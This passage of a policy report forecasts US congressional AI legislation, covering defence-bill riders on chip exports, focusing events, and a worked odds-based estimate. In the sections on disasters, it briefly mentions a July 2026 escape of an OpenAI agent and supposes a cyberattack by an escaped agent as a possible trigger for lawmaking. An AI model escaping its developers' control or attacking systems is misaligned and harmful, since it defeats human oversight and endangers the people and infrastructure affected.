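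A bill can skip a round of negotiation if both chambers consider the same text. The House passed the Senate's version of the Take It Down Act, which then went straight to the president. The House and Senate have passed different versions of COPPA 2.0, which has not become law. Matching texts save time only if leaders want to act. The House could send the DEFIANCE Act to the president by passing the Senate's bill unchanged, but it has not held a vote. Confidence that matching texts help is moderate.

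### Two tests of a must-pass vehicle

Riders on the annual defence bill still usually need the agreement of the responsible committee chairs. Two recent attempts show how much attaching a measure to that bill helps by itself.

Congress first tried to put chip export limits in the defence bill in 2025, through the GAIN AI Act. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, led a lobbying campaign against the act, and negotiators removed it. The White House backed Nvidia, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

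Supporters tried again in July 2026, when Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The act would bar sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months. Two related bills moved with it, and Beijing objected to all three (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Nvidia and its rival AMD lobbied the administration that autumn to remove or soften the limits (Mills, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, 2026). Outside the companies, Tiahrt argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that the bill should not harm the American chip industry.

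Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott, whose committee handles export controls, first publicly backed the measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Scott then led a public hearing where senators questioned Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang about the diversion of advanced chips to China. On 8 December the House published the final text of the defense bill, which included all three bills. The Business Times reported on 9 December that Congress was on track to pass it within days.

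The legislative vehicle and the main corporate opponent were the same in both years, but the outcomes look likely to differ, probably because of a committee chair's agreement and fresh anger at Nvidia's management. The final defence bill also covers water projects, forests and the State Department, according to the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), so a measure can be included even if it has little to do with defence.

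The chip-limit case is weaker evidence about bills that impose safety duties, because chip limits restrict a few companies' foreign sales and extend controls that the government already runs. A reporting rule for American developers would have more domestic opponents.

In their June draft, Obernolte and Trahan included an extension of a law that needed renewing, instead of attaching their AI provisions to a must-pass bill. The draft would have extended the cybersecurity information-sharing law through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Banks and utilities want that extension, so they had a reason to support a bill that was mostly about AI.

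The tactic works only if Congress has no easier way to renew the law, but Congress could extend it through stopgap spending bills, which keep the government funded for a short time. A September stopgap moved the law's expiry date to 11 December (DiMolfetta (2026), *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). By November, industry groups were asking for the long extension in the defence bill instead (DiMolfetta (2026), *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). On 8 December, House members put another brief extension into a stopgap that would fund the government through 19 March 2027.

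The next Congress will write two defence bills, due in December 2027 and December 2028, and several spending bills. An AI safety law is most likely to pass as part of one of these. There is high confidence that attaching a measure to a larger bill helps when the responsible committee chairs already accept it, but low confidence that doing so can save a measure they oppose.

The table summarises the features and their grades.

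| Feature | Likely effect | Best evidence | Counterexample | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rules, compared with a duty of care or blocking power | Raises | Final state frontier laws | TikTok law | High against a duty of care, moderate against a narrow blocking power |
| Broad preemption alone | Lowers | 99–1 Senate vote | None since 2025 | High |
| Narrow preemption traded for duties | Raises | 2016 chemical law | FRONTIER has not moved | Moderate |
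| Some leading developers in favour | Raises | SB 53, FOSTA | DEFIANCE, KOSA | Moderate |
| White House opposed | Lowers | Study of 98 issues | None overridden since 2021 | High |
| White House in favour | Raises | Take It Down Act | Cybersecurity law | Moderate |
| Sponsor chairs the committee | Raises | Volden and Wiseman | Garbarino's bill | Moderate |
| Must-pass vehicle | Raises, if chairs agree | Chip limits, 2026 | GAIN AI Act, 2025 | High |
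| Existing agency | Raises slightly | Bennet's failed commission | Consumer bureau, 2010 | Low |
| Focus on children | Raises slightly | Take It Down Act | KOSA, EARN IT | Low |
| Limits on a Chinese company or sales to China | Raises | TikTok law | GAIN AI Act, 2025 | Moderate |
| Matching House and Senate texts | Raises | Take It Down Act | DEFIANCE | Moderate |
| Exemptions for small firms | Unclear | State revenue thresholds | AICOA | Low |

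### What a disaster can change

Many people who follow AI policy expect Congress to act only after something goes badly wrong. Political scientists call such a shock a focusing event. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon argued that a major change becomes possible when officials see a problem at a time when a workable proposal already exists and the political mood is favourable. He called these openings policy windows. They tend to close quickly, so people who start drafting after the event are often too late to use one, unlike those who have spent years promoting a solution.

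Thomas Birkland tested part of this idea in *After Disaster* (1997) by studying congressional and press attention to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Disasters usually increased attention, but the policy that followed depended on who had organised beforehand. A community of scientists and engineers had proposals ready when earthquakes struck, but there was no such community for hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief. After nuclear accidents, established opponents and defenders of the industry argued with each other, and policy changed less.

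A disaster can break a deadlock over preemption much like the one over AI, and oil spills are the clearest example. For more than a decade, Congress failed to pass a general law on oil spill liability, partly because the House and Senate disagreed over whether to override state law. In March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990, which left stricter state liability laws in place.

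The 1962 drug amendments are the best-known law to follow a near-disaster. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in 1959 and in 1961 introduced a bill aimed largely at high prices. By June 1962 other senators had stripped out much of it. In July the Washington Post reported that Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. The manufacturer had already given it to more than a thousand American doctors for trials. The Senate passed a strengthened bill 78 to 0 in August, and President Kennedy signed the law on 10 October, less than three months after the article.

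The 1962 Kefauver-Harris Amendments made companies prove that a drug worked before they could sell it. They also required the FDA to approve a drug before it went on sale, whereas previously a drug could be sold if the agency did not object in time. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, so the effectiveness rule had little to do with the danger that got the law passed, and came instead from work already under way. According to Daniel Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010), FDA officials had already been pushing companies for evidence of effectiveness in the 1950s. Thalidomide did not help Kefauver's main price measures, and Congress dropped them.

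These cases suggest that after an AI disaster, Congress would pass a version of whatever bill was ready, and that the kind of disaster would influence which bill it chose. A cyberattack by an escaped agent would make incident reporting and emergency powers more likely to pass. A child's death after conversations with a chatbot would do the same for chatbot rules, but neither event would do much for a general duty of care.

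Congress often passes no law after a shocking event. The 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax exposed the data of about 147 million people, and Congress still has not passed a general privacy law. The July 2026 escape of an OpenAI agent also gave senators a reason to act. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that by mid-September Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing leaders for a vote on their AI bill. That week, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that members were more willing to regulate AI than before, but that legislation might not come quickly. The Senate talks stalled two weeks later.

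### A worked forecast

We can estimate the chance that the next Congress enacts a law requiring frontier developers to publish safety plans or report serious incidents by starting with a base rate, converting it to odds, and multiplying the odds by a factor for each way the bill differs from the average case. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 25 percent chance is odds of one to three, or 0.33.

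The best available base rate comes from proposals with 80 percent public support, 43 percent of which became policy within four years. If the chance is the same each year, the chance over two years is 1 − √(1 − 0.43), or 24.5 percent. The odds are 0.245 / 0.755, or 0.325.

The factors in the next table are judgements informed by the evidence on each feature. The table has no factor for attachment to a must-pass bill, because the base rate already counts proposals that became law inside other bills.

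| Difference from the average popular proposal | Factor |
|---|---|
| The bill requires reports, not a duty of care | 1.5 |
| Some leading developers support it | 1.5 |
| The White House prefers voluntary commitments | 0.6 |
| The parties disagree over preemption | 0.6 |
| AI is advancing quickly, and new incidents are likely | 2.0 |

The factors multiply to 1.62. The new odds are 0.325 × 1.62, or 0.526, which is a chance of 34 percent.

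Changing the base rate changes the answer far more than adjusting any single factor.

| Base rate | Starting chance | Chance after the same factors |
|---|---|---|
| All introduced bills | 2% | 3% |
| The 98 lobbying issues, significant change within two years | 17% | 25% |
| Proposals with 80% support, over two years | 24.5% | 34% |
| The nine technology bills compared earlier | 44% | 56% |

The estimate in the first row is too low because most introduced bills have no serious backing. Raising it from 2 percent to 24.5 percent multiplies the odds by 16, which is plausible for a bill with senior sponsors, public support and news coverage. The estimate in the last row is too high because laws that passed were deliberately included in the comparison. The two middle rows, at 25 and 34 percent, are more reasonable starting points.

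The factors could also be wrong. If each were too high or too low by a factor of 1.4, and all five erred in the same direction, the combined error would be 1.4 to the fifth power, or 5.4, and the chance could be anywhere from 9 to 74 percent. Independent errors would partly cancel out, typically leaving a combined error of 1.4 raised to the square root of five, or about 2.1, and a range of 20 to 53 percent.

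The errors are not fully independent, since a White House that wanted preemption might drop its objection to reporting rules in exchange for it. This link makes a deal more likely than the separate factors imply. A fair estimate is 35 percent, with a range of 20 to 50.

### Five forecasts for January 2027 to January 2029

The forecasts cover the 120th Congress, which runs from 3 January 2027 to 3 January 2029. A measure counts if it becomes a public law of that Congress, either on its own or as part of another bill. Executive orders and voluntary commitments do not count.

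| Outcome | Resolves yes if a law | Chance | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency or incident reporting | Requires frontier developers to publish safety plans or report serious incidents to the federal government | 35% | 20–50% |
| Duty of care for frontier developers | Requires reasonable care, or an equivalent standard, to prevent catastrophic harm, and lets an agency or court enforce it | 6% | 2–12% |
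| Power to block a model | Lets a federal official or court stop or delay a model's release or use because it is dangerous, whoever owns it | 12% | 5–22% |
| Child-safety law for chatbots | Puts duties on companies whose chatbots minors use, such as disclosures or parental consent | 40% | 25–55% |
| Preemption without new duties | Bars states for at least a year from enforcing laws on AI development, and puts no new safety duties on developers | 3% | 1–7% |

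The outcomes overlap, so the chances do not add up to 100 percent. For example, a law like FRONTIER would satisfy both the first and third rows.

Slightly more than half of the estimated 35 percent chance of a transparency or incident reporting law comes from a deal that overrides similar state laws, and the rest from a law that leaves them alone. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says the new Democratic majorities could bring a federal standard, but also notes that AI was rarely a headline issue in the campaign. If Trump said he would sign FRONTIER, the estimate would rise to about 55 percent. A Cantwell bill with Republican cosponsors on her committee might do the same. The estimate would fall if a court ruled that mandatory safety reports are unconstitutional compelled speech, or if no text got into the defence bill in December 2027.

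**Duty of care.** The estimate is low because governors, House Republicans and Senate negotiators have all had trouble with open-ended standards. If Congress passed KOSA with its duty of care intact, the precedent might double the chance for AI. A bill that replaced the duty with a requirement to give the commerce secretary evidence on request would also do better, if a court could still enforce that requirement.

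If Congress gives the government the power to block an AI model, it will probably do so as part of a transparency law. About a third of the likely versions of such a law include that power. A serious incident that officials said they had lacked the authority to stop would raise the estimated chance of passage most. A successful use of existing emergency powers against a model would lower it, because members could say the government already had the tools it needed.

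The House has passed rules on chatbots and children as part of the KIDS Act, and a Senate committee has approved its own. Passage is more likely because the rules are specific and the White House supports action on child safety. The main risk is that leaders keep the rules tied to KOSA and the dispute over its duty of care. If a separate chatbot bill reached the Senate floor, the estimated chance of enactment would rise above 50 percent. If Congress enacted the KIDS Act before 3 January 2027, that law would fall outside the forecast window, and the chance of another by 2029 would drop below 10 percent.

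A bill that preempts state AI laws without adding new duties would have to pass a Congress in which Democrats control both chambers, and this version lost in the Senate even under Republicans. Its most likely route is a short pause on state laws in a spending deal late in the Congress. The estimated chance of passage would not rise much unless leading Democrats proposed such a pause. It could fall if the Supreme Court struck down a state AI law, because that would give the industry some of what it wants without Congress.

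### Comparing the estimates with prediction markets

The five estimates rest on past outcomes and judgement, so they could be checked independently against prices on Kalshi or Polymarket, or a community forecast on Metaculus. Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket buy contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, and the price in cents is roughly the percentage chance they assign to it. Metaculus combines forecasts from people who do not have to bet money. A comparison is fair only if the questions match. For example, a contract on "an AI bill" could pay out on a research programme, which Congress passes far more easily than duties on developers.

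The chance of passage depends as much on the deadline as on the wording. The 118th Congress enacted only 34 of its 274 laws, or 12 percent, in its first year. If an AI reporting law followed that pattern, a 35 percent chance over two years would mean only about a 4 percent chance by the end of 2027. But a defence bill passes every December and could carry the AI provision, so the chance for 2027 is probably nearer 10 percent. A prediction-market price of 10 cents for that year would therefore be consistent with the 35 percent two-year estimate, although it looks much lower.

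Prices for unlikely events also tend to be too high when the deadline is far away. Suppose a contract on preemption without new duties cost 5 cents, and a trader thought the true chance was 3 percent. To bet against it, she would have to tie up 95 cents until January 2029 for an expected profit of 2 cents. Unless the market paid interest, she would earn more from a savings account, so the price could stay at 5 cents even if most traders agreed with her. A 15-point gap between price and estimate on the reporting law or the chatbot law would be a much better reason to reconsider the estimates.
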